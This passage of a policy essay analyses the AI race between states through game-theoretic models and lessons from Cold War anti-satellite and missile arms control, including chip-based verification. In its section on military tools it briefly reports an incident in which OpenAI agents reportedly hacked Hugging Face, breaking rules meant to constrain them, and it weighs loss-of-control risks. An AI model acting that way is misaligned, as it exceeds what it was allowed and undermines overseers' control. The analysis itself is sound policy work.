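If a state values its own success at 10, its rival's at 5 and a disaster at 0, e is 0.5. If the rival could also use the AI to break into the state's military networks or find its missile launchers, the rival's success might be worth nothing to the state, and e would rise to 1. Military usefulness therefore has the same effect as enmity in the model. With a lead of 0.2, this rise in e increases the risk of disaster from 60 to 80 percent.

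The main argument for restraint comes from the same fraction. If a disaster is worth −40 instead of 0, e falls to 10/50, or 0.2, and the leader can take full precautions even though losing is as bad as before. Much of the debate about racing is over the size of this fraction. Military advantage increases the numerator, and the harm from a disaster increases the denominator.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity (e) by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A state can also lower its own e unilaterally by repairing its networks and hiding its launchers.

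The model also has a surprising result about information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting precautions gains little. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
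| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because none can tell when skipping precautions would be worth the risk. Teams that know only their own capability skip precautions when they are weak, while those that also know their rival's do so when the two are close. This complicates the case for verification. An inspector who confirms that a rival is taking precautions makes restraint easier to trust, but reporting how capable the rival's AI is may lead both sides to take fewer. The United States and China already know a good deal about each other's capabilities from public tests and open-weight models.

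### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes him on both points and argues against racing. According to the paper, supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other state. They also believe that a country's security depends on who controls AGI, and that at least one rival is racing or soon will be.

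If all of this is true, a state gains enormously by racing alone (T) and is subjugated if it restrains itself alone (S). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have similarly argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do, though both lead companies that hope to build it.

Supporters of racing often accept that AGI is dangerous. Some argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them, so slower development would also slow safety research. Aschenbrenner went further and argued that racing could make AI safer. In his view, a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, and could then lead an international safety regime from a position of strength.

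Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports part of this argument. At e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, while one who is ahead by 0.6 runs a 40 percent risk. But the benefit depends on the gap between the two states, not on the leader's speed. If the rival speeds up in response, the gap may stay the same, and both states reach the dangerous stage sooner. A government with a lead must also be willing to use it for safety, even though it may still fear that its rival will catch up.

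*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also questions the plan's final stage. That stage assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it, and that the United States could then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the United States would want a safety regime, although according to the paper the Trump administration shows little concern for safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

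Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, explains why governments might race even if they knew it would leave them all worse off. The paper is preliminary, was written by a consultant with AI assistance, and does not recommend racing. Dasdan argues that earlier arms control was easier because it dealt with weapons that had little economic value. Inspectors could also tell reactor fuel from bomb material by the uranium's enrichment level. With AI, the same models, hardware and training methods serve civilian and military purposes, so a government that gave up AI for cyber operations, intelligence and autonomous weapons would have to give up economic growth as well.

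The claim fits the development of Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to attack software came from its ability to program. It fits the use of AI less well, because Anthropic could limit who used Mythos Preview, and the Maven targeting system depends on classified data and trained staff that no civilian customer has. States may therefore be able to separate military from civilian uses of a model even when they cannot separate military from civilian development.

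Dasdan also makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rivals do. The second is that the winner would probably deploy an unsafe system and end up worse off for winning. If the second claim is true, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival (T) is lower than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), so racing is no longer dominant. The two claims are compatible only if governments underestimate the danger, which Dasdan accepts they may do.

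### The case that self-interest favors restraint

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, which called the race a trust dilemma, argues that the racers' main assumption is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before it arrives, and the danger grows with the size of the advantage. A race would also leave less time to make the technology safe. In Roussel and colleagues' summary, the argument concludes that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state.

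Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their own case as four payoff matrices. The payoffs are symmetric between the two states, so four numbers describe each matrix. They use different letters from those used here and intend the numbers only as rankings.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | When restraint is rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race as its supporters see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
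| A mutual race brings catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Only if the rival is certain to restrain |
| Cooperation reduces the shared risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the state trusts its rival enough |

The second row lowers P, the payoff from a mutual race, to reflect risks such as AI escaping human control, deliberate misuse and preventive war. Military uses of AI also lower P. AI could help an army locate an enemy's nuclear missiles and submarines, and automated weapons could threaten the command systems that a country needs to retaliate. Nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons would keep them closer to launch. Lowering P does not change the game, however, because a state still does better by racing than by holding back when its rival is restrained.

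That temptation is absent in the third row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single improvement would let its owner dominate a rival whose AI was only slightly worse. Dominance might require a very long lead, and a rival could shorten that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the leader's project. They also cite historical work by Ding and Dafoe, who think military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which better software does not build by itself.

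The fourth row is the least well supported. It raises R to 5 because cooperation could reduce the shared dangers, for example through joint safety research or enforceable rules, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely such cooperation is. Without the higher R, the argument supports only the third row's conclusion, that restraint is rational only for a state that is certain about its rival.

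They also consider a state whose rival is already racing. If most of the danger will exist anyway, the state might as well try to win. They decline to say what it should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no real rival is like that. In the game's terms, a state lowers p, the chance that its rival holds back, by racing and raises it by holding back itself. Predicting that a race is inevitable could therefore help to cause one.

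They cited three signs that no such race was under way in 2025: governments had invested little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many leading models. *Triple Risk*, from 2026, finds that China still does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. This lends some support to a higher p, although a government could keep such a project secret.

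### When a moratorium would hold

Roussel and colleagues quantify when two states would each choose a moratorium. Each state can pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or race, which gives it a better chance of winning but a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, while a loss of control harms each state by C. W is the winner's advantage, which depends partly on how quickly the winner can turn AI into military power.

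Their condition for a state to pause when its rival pauses is easier to follow in a rearranged form. Let g be the share of a racing state's wins that it would not have had without racing. Each of those wins gains it W. But every win while racing also carries a 15 percent chance of turning a payoff of 1 into −C, which is a loss of 1 + C. The state therefore pauses when

0.15(1 + C) ≥ gW.

The model is closer to the earlier one than it may seem, because a state pauses when its enmity is low enough. Dividing both sides of the condition for pausing by g(1 + C) gives W/(1 + C) ≤ 0.15/g, and W/(1 + C) is the enmity e in Armstrong and colleagues' model on this scale.

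For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following thresholds for C, where σ measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides the winner.

| Conditions | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), little luck (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
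| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), little luck (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At a ratio of 1.6 or more, each state would keep to a moratorium if its rival did. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing is also stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

A lead changes these results, which matters for the United States and China. If one state is ahead by 0.2 in the first row, it pauses regardless of what its rival does once C reaches about 1.4. The laggard does not pause until C reaches about 3.6. Racing would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so racing would account for most of its wins. Between the two thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A moratorium therefore has to satisfy the laggard, even if the leader proposes it.

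Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins. This is true even after a mutual pause, so the modelled pause is closer to a safe delay than to a lasting ban. In a winner-takes-all race between equals, a state that agreed to pause would still have a 50 percent chance of getting nothing.

The paper, a preprint, also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control. Its examples of official action, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the first AI safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how governments see the danger now. *Triple Risk* describes a later American administration determined to remove regulatory barriers and win.

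### Racing without giving up safeguards

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines whether a government that rejects a moratorium would compete better with fewer rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that states must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief makes sense only if rules slow development substantially, extra speed produces a lasting lead, and a lead gained without regulation makes a country safer.

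Abiri disputes all three. Abiri answers the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That figure is from 2025, but the British estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in cyber skills also suggests that leads are short. Abiri answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental regulation, so it is weaker evidence about AI.

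The second point corresponds to µ in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If rules barely slow a team down, it gains little by cutting them, and µ is high. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and e = 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the average risk of disaster from 67 to 42 percent, although the teams are no friendlier. A government could accept this argument for keeping its own rules even if it doubts that its rival will agree to anything.

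Cyber operations are most relevant to Abiri's third objection. Abiri counts cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation among the most immediate dangers and argues that weaker oversight would make them worse. A state that removed safeguards to get ahead of a foreign rival could face more attacks at home from criminals and smaller states using the same technology. A defense ministry can already measure the harm from such attacks, unlike the harm from a distant superintelligence.

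*Triple Risk* examines relations between the governments themselves. If one state had secretly broken into the other's military networks, the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it was, so both sides could expect to win. The paper treats it as less certain that fear of superintelligence would lead to preventive war, since many leaders may regard the technology as science fiction until it is close.

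One of its proposals, that states share methods for controlling AI, needs no treaty. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learns how to control AI has a reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such help makes the rival safer without requiring it to give anything up.

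These papers are not fully independent of one another. Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, *Triple Risk* and the paper by Roussel and colleagues. Two of his co-authors on the last paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. These ties don't count against the arguments themselves, but they make the papers' agreement weak evidence that the wider field shares their view.

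### What the disagreement depends on

Supporters and opponents of racing disagree partly about the chance of losing control. A small change to the game shows how much this matters. Start with the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing: R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Now suppose that any race, whether one state runs it or both do, has a probability q of causing a disaster that costs each state L. T, P and S all fall by qL, while R stays at 3. The trust a state needs before it restrains becomes

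p ≥ 2 / (qL + 1).

No level of trust is enough unless qL is at least 1. The following values are illustrative.

| What the government believes | q | L | qL | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is dangerous | 15% | 20 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Superintelligence is probably controllable | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | No level is enough |
| A military tool may cause a limited accident | 15% | 2 | 0.3 | No level is enough |

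The first two governments agree on how bad a disaster would be but reach opposite conclusions, and research cannot yet settle which of them is right. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The respondents were giving informed opinions about an event that has never happened, so a government that wants to race can find experts who support a lower figure.

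The disaster lowers P and S equally in this example, so it gives no reason for restraint to a state that is certain its rival will race. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a state that pauses may still win, so its caution makes the world safer even while its rival races. If C is high enough, the state pauses alone.

The other large disagreement is whether a lead would be decisive. Aschenbrenner's side often relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its successors so quickly that a lead of months becomes overwhelming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid change would also make losing control more likely, so the leader might not keep the advantage. Some analysts fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or build a leakproof missile defense. *Triple Risk* reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat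 such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. The cases of cyber operations and targeting support the skeptics' view of present systems, but they cannot show what would happen after an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the argument extends to military tools

The argument from loss of control applies poorly to tools that work without risking catastrophe. It still has some relevance because *Triple Risk* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them. A military cyber agent could do the same, but the damage would usually be limited, as in the table's last row. A government might accept frequent small accidents in return for a useful weapon.

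The doubts about decisive advantage also apply here. A targeting system or a better tool for finding flaws will not let one state dominate the world, which lowers T, but the tool is still useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explicitly exclude such gains from their argument. They say that a race needs a finish line, which is why there is no race for gross domestic product, and that falling behind is much less frightening when the loser can catch up. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore does not cover an army that wants a modest advantage over its neighbor.

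The models of Armstrong and Roussel also represent such an army poorly. In both, a competitor gains speed only by cutting safety, so states with a perfectly safe tool would have no way to race. But real states compete over reliable weapons by spending more and deploying them sooner. The four basic payoffs are more useful for military tools, and they suggest different games for different uses.

| Use | Likely payoffs | What follows |
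|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws in one's own software | Both states gain if both do it, so P is above R | Restraint would serve neither |
| Faster targeting | The state that adopts it alone gains, and mutual adoption cancels much of the gain | A prisoner's dilemma, with moderate stakes |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems | Mutual use could start a nuclear war, so P is extremely low | Each state has a strong interest in mutual restraint |

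These are judgments rather than measurements, and a tool for finding flaws can belong in more than one row. But the table suggests that arguments for restraint are strongest for uses that share some of superintelligence's danger. Even a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence can see that blinding a rival's nuclear command system could lead the rival to fire its missiles.

Demand for ordinary tools could still contribute to a race toward superintelligence. If Dasdan is right that civilian and military development are inseparable, an army that pays for better cyber and planning models also pays for more capable models in general. Two governments could each buy tools that seemed worthwhile and together increase a danger that neither had chosen. This effect would be weaker if armies gain most from organizing data and staff around existing models, as Maven's record suggests, because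 they could then do without more capable AI. They might still want it if they came to believe that a rival's next model would make older ones useless.

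## The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons, and what they imply for AI agreements

Two states can fail to agree on mutual restraint even when both prefer it to an arms race. Governments usually try to build the trust they need through verification, but inspectors who can detect cheating can also learn their host's secrets. A state cannot safely sign an agreement if it needs inspections to trust its rival but would risk too much by admitting the rival's inspectors.

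*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that some technologies are much more likely than others to put states in this position because they differ in distinguishability and integration.

A state needs more monitoring when a technology's military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones. How hard this is depends on the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly its owner could convert it from civilian to military use. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that a cargo ship lacks, so a foreign intelligence service can recognize one while it is still in the shipyard. Biotechnology is much harder to judge from outside, partly because some lethal agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

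High integration makes monitoring riskier for the state that accepts it. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones, and inspectors visit factories that make civilian ones. They might learn the weak points of military drones that the treaty allows, how many drones the country could build in a war, and the design of power systems that its companies sell. An enemy could use some of this information to choose targets, and a competitor could copy the power systems. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn much less about the host's other forces, because the plant has little to do with those forces.

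| | High distinguishability | Low distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects: states can spot violations without learning much else (long-range missiles after 1970) | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear energy) |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships) | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (anti-satellite and cyber weapons) |

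The game of restraint and racing can show how the two problems interact. Let m be the probability that monitoring catches a cheating rival early enough for the state to race too, so that it gets P instead of S. Let d be what the state loses in secrets by accepting inspections, whether or not its rival cheats. It restrains when

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − m)(P − S) + d.

With the starting payoffs used earlier (R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0), the threshold becomes

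p ≥ (2(1 − m) + d) / (1 + 2(1 − m)).

The values of m and d below are illustrative.

| Technology | Monitoring | m | d | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Distinguishable and niche | The state's own satellites | 0.8 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Indistinguishable and niche | Inspectors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Distinguishable and integrated | The state's own intelligence | 0.6 | 0 | 0.44 |
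| Dead zone | The state's own intelligence | 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Dead zone | Inspectors | 0.8 | 1.2 | No level is enough |

In the dead zone, a state can have either monitoring that detects almost no violations or monitoring whose drawbacks outweigh the agreement's benefits. With the first kind, it needs to trust the other state nearly as much as it would with no monitoring. Two states that already trusted each other could still agree, but verification would do little to help states that did not.

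### How space became harder to control

Anti-satellite weapons are Vaynman and Volpe's main example, partly because space was once an easy case. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The treaty did not provide for verification, because American officials expected their intelligence agencies to recognize an orbiting bomb. Satellites then did a few specialized jobs, and military satellites differed from civilian ones in design and behavior.

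Both conditions changed during the 1970s. Spacecraft became able to maneuver close to one another, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union feared that the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian, could attack Soviet satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. American officials worried that Soviet dockings could disguise an attack. Satellites had also become part of ordinary military operations, including navigation and targeting, and companies were using them for shipping and surveying.

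Both countries had already worked on anti-satellite weapons. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, dates the first test to 1959, when an American missile passed within 20 miles of a satellite. The United States later kept nuclear-armed interceptors on two Pacific islands and formally retired the last of them in 1975. The Soviet Union tested its own weapon from 1968 to 1971 and again from 1976 to 1978. The second series alarmed American officials. In March 1977, President Carter announced that he had proposed limits to Moscow, and the Pentagon said it was accelerating its military space programs.

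### The talks of 1978 and 1979

American and Soviet negotiators met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* sets out the treaty framework American officials had settled on. The treaty would have banned testing anti-satellite weapons in space, using them, and interfering with the other side's satellites, but allowed research and tests on the ground. According to the CIA's *ASAT Arms Control Paper*, the Soviet delegation in Helsinki seemed open to a ban on hostile acts but would not discuss a comprehensive ban or an end to tests in space.

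The Space Shuttle soon became a point of dispute, with Soviet delegates repeatedly asking for the treaty to cover it. The Americans answered that they would never use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. The Americans in turn suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that these disagreements had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which other scholars blame for ending them.

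American records from the first half of 1979 show more hope for an agreement. After the Bern round, Vance wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that a first agreement might be possible at the coming summit if the Soviet Union accepted a one-year ban on tests. In May, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* reported that the Vienna talks were making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft. Vance may have been too optimistic, and American diplomats had reason to sound encouraging to the Soviet ambassador. But these documents suggest that the difficulty of verification had not yet ruled out a modest agreement. A short ban on tests is also easier to check than a ban on every spacecraft that could damage a satellite.

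The two countries' programs were also at different stages, which *ASAT Arms Control* calls a substantial obstacle. The United States considered the Soviet weapon operational, while the more advanced American one had never flown. A short ban would have stopped Soviet tests while American engineers continued their work on the ground. A permanent ban might have left the United States behind for good. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wanted to keep the option of testing. Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, quotes him as saying that the United States needed tests against targets in space to have confidence in its weapon. The laggard's problem arose here too, and verification does not solve it.

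### Soviet drafts and American refusals

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly negotiated in 1981–82, though Vaynman and Volpe count this as a second failed negotiation. In August 1981 the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations that would have banned weapons in orbit, including on reusable piloted craft. In a White House memo, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the flight of the shuttle Columbia had probably prompted the proposal. The United States declined to negotiate on this draft or on a broader one from 1983.

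The drafts show how hard it was even to define what a treaty should ban. The 1981 version did not ban ground-launched weapons, so both countries could have kept their existing programs. The 1983 version required states to destroy their anti-satellite systems but did not define the term. It was unclear, for example, whether it covered the Soviet missile defenses around Moscow, which might also have been able to hit satellites. That draft also barred any military use of piloted spacecraft. *ASAT Arms Control* says the United States was unlikely to accept this, because the shuttle launched government satellites, including some that monitored arms treaties.

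The strongest evidence for the theory is a Reagan administration report to Congress from March 1984, which describes both halves of the dead zone. As quoted by Vaynman and Volpe, the administration said that some systems built for other missions were inherently capable of attacking satellites, which made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. Closer inspection might have helped, but the administration warned that the information this would disclose could create "an unacceptable risk".

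Reagan's cover letter (Reagan Library, 1984) gives a fuller list of obstacles, including verification, the variety of threats to American satellites, and the danger from Soviet satellites that could guide attacks on American forces. Inspections could not have removed that last danger. The administration wanted to be able to shoot those satellites down, so it might have refused even a treaty it could verify.

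The superpowers tried again to reach an agreement in 1987–89. Vaynman and Volpe write that American officials insisted on the importance of inspections but would not accept the risks to their own secrets. But the memo Vaynman and Volpe cite for the American demand dates from January 1985, more than two years before those talks. By May 1987, Reagan (1987) had said he was "personally committed to developing an operational U.S. ASAT" (anti-satellite weapon).

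The comparison with missiles is more persuasive. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, so general distrust cannot explain their failure to agree on anti-satellite weapons. But the outcomes may have differed partly because of what Washington wanted. If the Reagan administration preferred to build these weapons alone rather than accept mutual restraint, verification would not have helped.

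### Why missiles and reactors were easier

Missiles are a cleaner test because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites had found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space program used the same rockets and launch facilities as the military, so the Americans wanted to inspect civilian and military sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

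Over the following years, space rockets and military missiles became less alike. Space rockets became larger to lift heavier loads and flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. The Soviet Union put its military missiles in hardened underground silos. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell one program from the other. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits on missiles.

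Other changes also helped. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments and their arsenals had become more equal, which Vaynman and Volpe accept made an agreement more attractive. They also accept that better satellite pictures helped each side to check it. But they note that the 1971 intelligence estimate cited differences between the rockets, not better cameras, as the reason for confidence. Their case for distinguishability is therefore stronger here than in the anti-satellite talks, although it still rests on one pair of countries.

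Civilian nuclear programs were as hard to distinguish from weapons programs as civilian space technology had become. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a country can take most of the steps toward a weapon within a civilian program. An American official argued in 1967 that satellites might locate a nuclear plant but usually could not show what went on inside. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore banned most of its members from acquiring weapons, allowed them to produce nuclear material, and required inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

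States could tolerate these inspections because nuclear plants were isolated from most military activity. West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear program. They also saw a benefit in being inspected, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not building a bomb. Disclosure can therefore help a state as long as the information reassures its rival more than it helps the rival plan an attack.

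Better instruments can also reduce what an inspection reveals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads, with little disruption to the missile units. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need a similar way to check one agreed fact while revealing little else.

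### The evidence from 24 technologies

To test the theory more widely, Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states in the modern era have used as a weapon or weapons platform, and arrived at 24. Five count twice because their distinguishability or integration changed over time, making 29 episodes. For each episode, they rated both properties as high or low and examined how they affected attempts at arms control.

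Five episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. Fujimoto and Benz report that decades of negotiation have failed to add one. They blame the variety of governments and companies involved, the global spread of research skills and the dual use of most of the technology. All three conditions also apply to AI. The convention is a weak exception because it shows that states can sign a treaty in the dead zone, but not that they can check whether others keep it.

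Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the theory predicts modest prospects in the two middle categories, so both success and failure there can count as support. For example, they rate both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the nuclear inspections of 1968 as strong support for the claim that inspections are difficult but sometimes possible.

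The theory is better at predicting what form agreements take. Treaties on warships in 1922 and 1930 relied on each navy's own intelligence, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. All three treaties fit the prediction for technology that is easy to recognize but widely used.

Some of the ratings are open to question. Motor vehicles count as strong support for the dead zone, although the study's summary lists no attempt to limit them. More importantly, chemical technology and modern biotechnology have the same ratings in the summary: low distinguishability, little military integration and high civilian integration. Yet it places biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals among the cases where inspection can work. The outcomes fit this placement, since the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system and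 the Biological Weapons Convention has none, but the ratings alone do not explain the difference in placement.

The chemical case also gives some encouragement to people who want inspections of AI. Chemical companies had valuable trade secrets, but they pressed governments to limit what inspectors could see rather than exclude inspectors altogether. The comparison is limited because chemical weapons had a narrow military role, while armed forces hope to use AI for almost everything.

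### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control military AI will fail for the same reasons the anti-satellite talks did. They expect military and civilian AI systems to look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. States would refuse that access because it could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products that use the same algorithms.

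The prediction goes beyond what the study tested. Its list of cases excludes components, support systems, manufacturing methods and technologies that mainly improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call AI an enabling technology, which puts it closer to the excluded group than to the 24 cases. They explain that including such technologies would have made the results look stronger, because most are hard to distinguish, widely used and free of any international limits. But they concede that states also had little to gain from restricting them, so the absence of a treaty on microprocessors, for example, may show only that no state wanted one.

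How well the study applies to AI therefore depends on how the AI is used. An AI agent that breaks into computer networks is a cyber weapon, and the study covers cyber weapons. States have considered limits on them and failed to agree. The Maven targeting system is a support tool, so it has no direct equivalent in the study. A staff assistant that drafts plans is even less like any of the study's cases.

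General-purpose models also make the detection problem worse than the study assumed in 2023, when it took for granted that a military system's inner workings would reveal its purpose. A bank and an army can now use the same model with the same parameters, so an inspector with complete access to the model could learn nothing about who uses it or for what. If the model is open-weight, inspecting it may not disclose much that is secret either. The revealing information is in users' inputs and the model's answers, which an army would guard closely.

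### Monitoring chips and data centers

One response is to monitor the hardware that trains and runs models rather than inspect the models themselves. Fujimoto and Benz observe that arms control has usually relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Software offers nothing obvious to measure in this way, but specialized AI chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity they use can all be measured. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data center is hard to hide. Counting is also easier while few companies can make the most advanced chips, and export controls depend on the same condition.

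The amount of computation needed to train a model is what makes this useful. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than C operations. A data center with N chips, each able to perform r operations a second and working at a fraction u of its capacity, would reach the limit in

t = C / (N × r × u) seconds.

A data center with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that rate, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 chips it would take about 290 days. These figures are only illustrative, but an inspector could use the same calculation to decide how often to check a site. A violation would occupy many chips for weeks, which gives inspectors time to notice it if they can see how the chips are being used.

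Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. A single server with eight chips can run many open-weight models, and eight chips are less than 0.01 percent of those in the larger data center in the example. An army could keep such a server in an ordinary office building.

| What an inspector wants to know | Whether monitoring chips could show it |
|---|---|
| Does the state have a large undeclared data center? | Often, from its power supply, its cooling equipment or missing chips |
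| Is the state training a model above an agreed size? | Probably, with reliable records of how the chips are used |
| Is an army running an existing model on a few servers? | Probably not, because the hardware is easy to hide |
| Is a known data center planning strikes or deliveries? | No, because the chips do the same kind of work in both cases |

A language model turns its input into numbers and multiplies them by its parameters, so the chips perform the same kinds of multiplication whether the input is a shipping schedule or a list of missile batteries. A record of power use, operations and traffic between chips might show whether a data center is training a model or running one, but not what the model is for. To learn that, an inspector would have to read the inputs and outputs, which raises the disclosure problem again.

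Monitoring chips therefore suits an agreement, such as a moratorium on superintelligence, that limits how large a model anyone may train, even for civilian purposes. It suits a ban on military planning tools much less, because inspectors would have to tell military planning from other uses of the same hardware. Capabilities would still grow under a size limit, since developers find ways to get more from the same amount of computation and can copy skills from larger models by distillation.

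Fujimoto and Benz propose a middle course of monitoring only the computing power that states use for military AI. They hope to avoid burdening civilian companies, and they suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in general ones, a hypothesis they leave for researchers to test. Even if they are right, inspectors would need to know which chips were used for military work. A state could evade monitoring by training a model in a commercial data center and then handing it to the army, much as the Pentagon already buys models that companies trained for civilian customers.

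Even counting chips reveals sensitive information. A rival could use a complete list of a country's data centers to estimate how much AI it could develop or run in a war, and to choose targets for missiles or sabotage. This is less risky than opening military databases to inspectors, but the risk grows as armed forces come to depend on the same data centers as everyone else.

### Limiting behavior instead of capability

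Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states can also avoid the dead zone by agreeing on what they will not do with a technology, instead of trying to limit who has it. States then need to observe only the effects of an action, so inspectors do not have to search laboratories or read code. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under this approach a state can respond only after the harm is done.

The SALT agreements included a rule of this kind. Each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, which both understood to include spy satellites. The agreements did not restrict weapons that could attack those satellites, and *ASAT Arms Control* notes that they did not protect satellites that supported combat. The two governments failed to limit anti-satellite weapons, but they did agree not to use them against some especially important targets. Each also had a reason to keep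 the promise, because it needed its own satellites to watch the other side.

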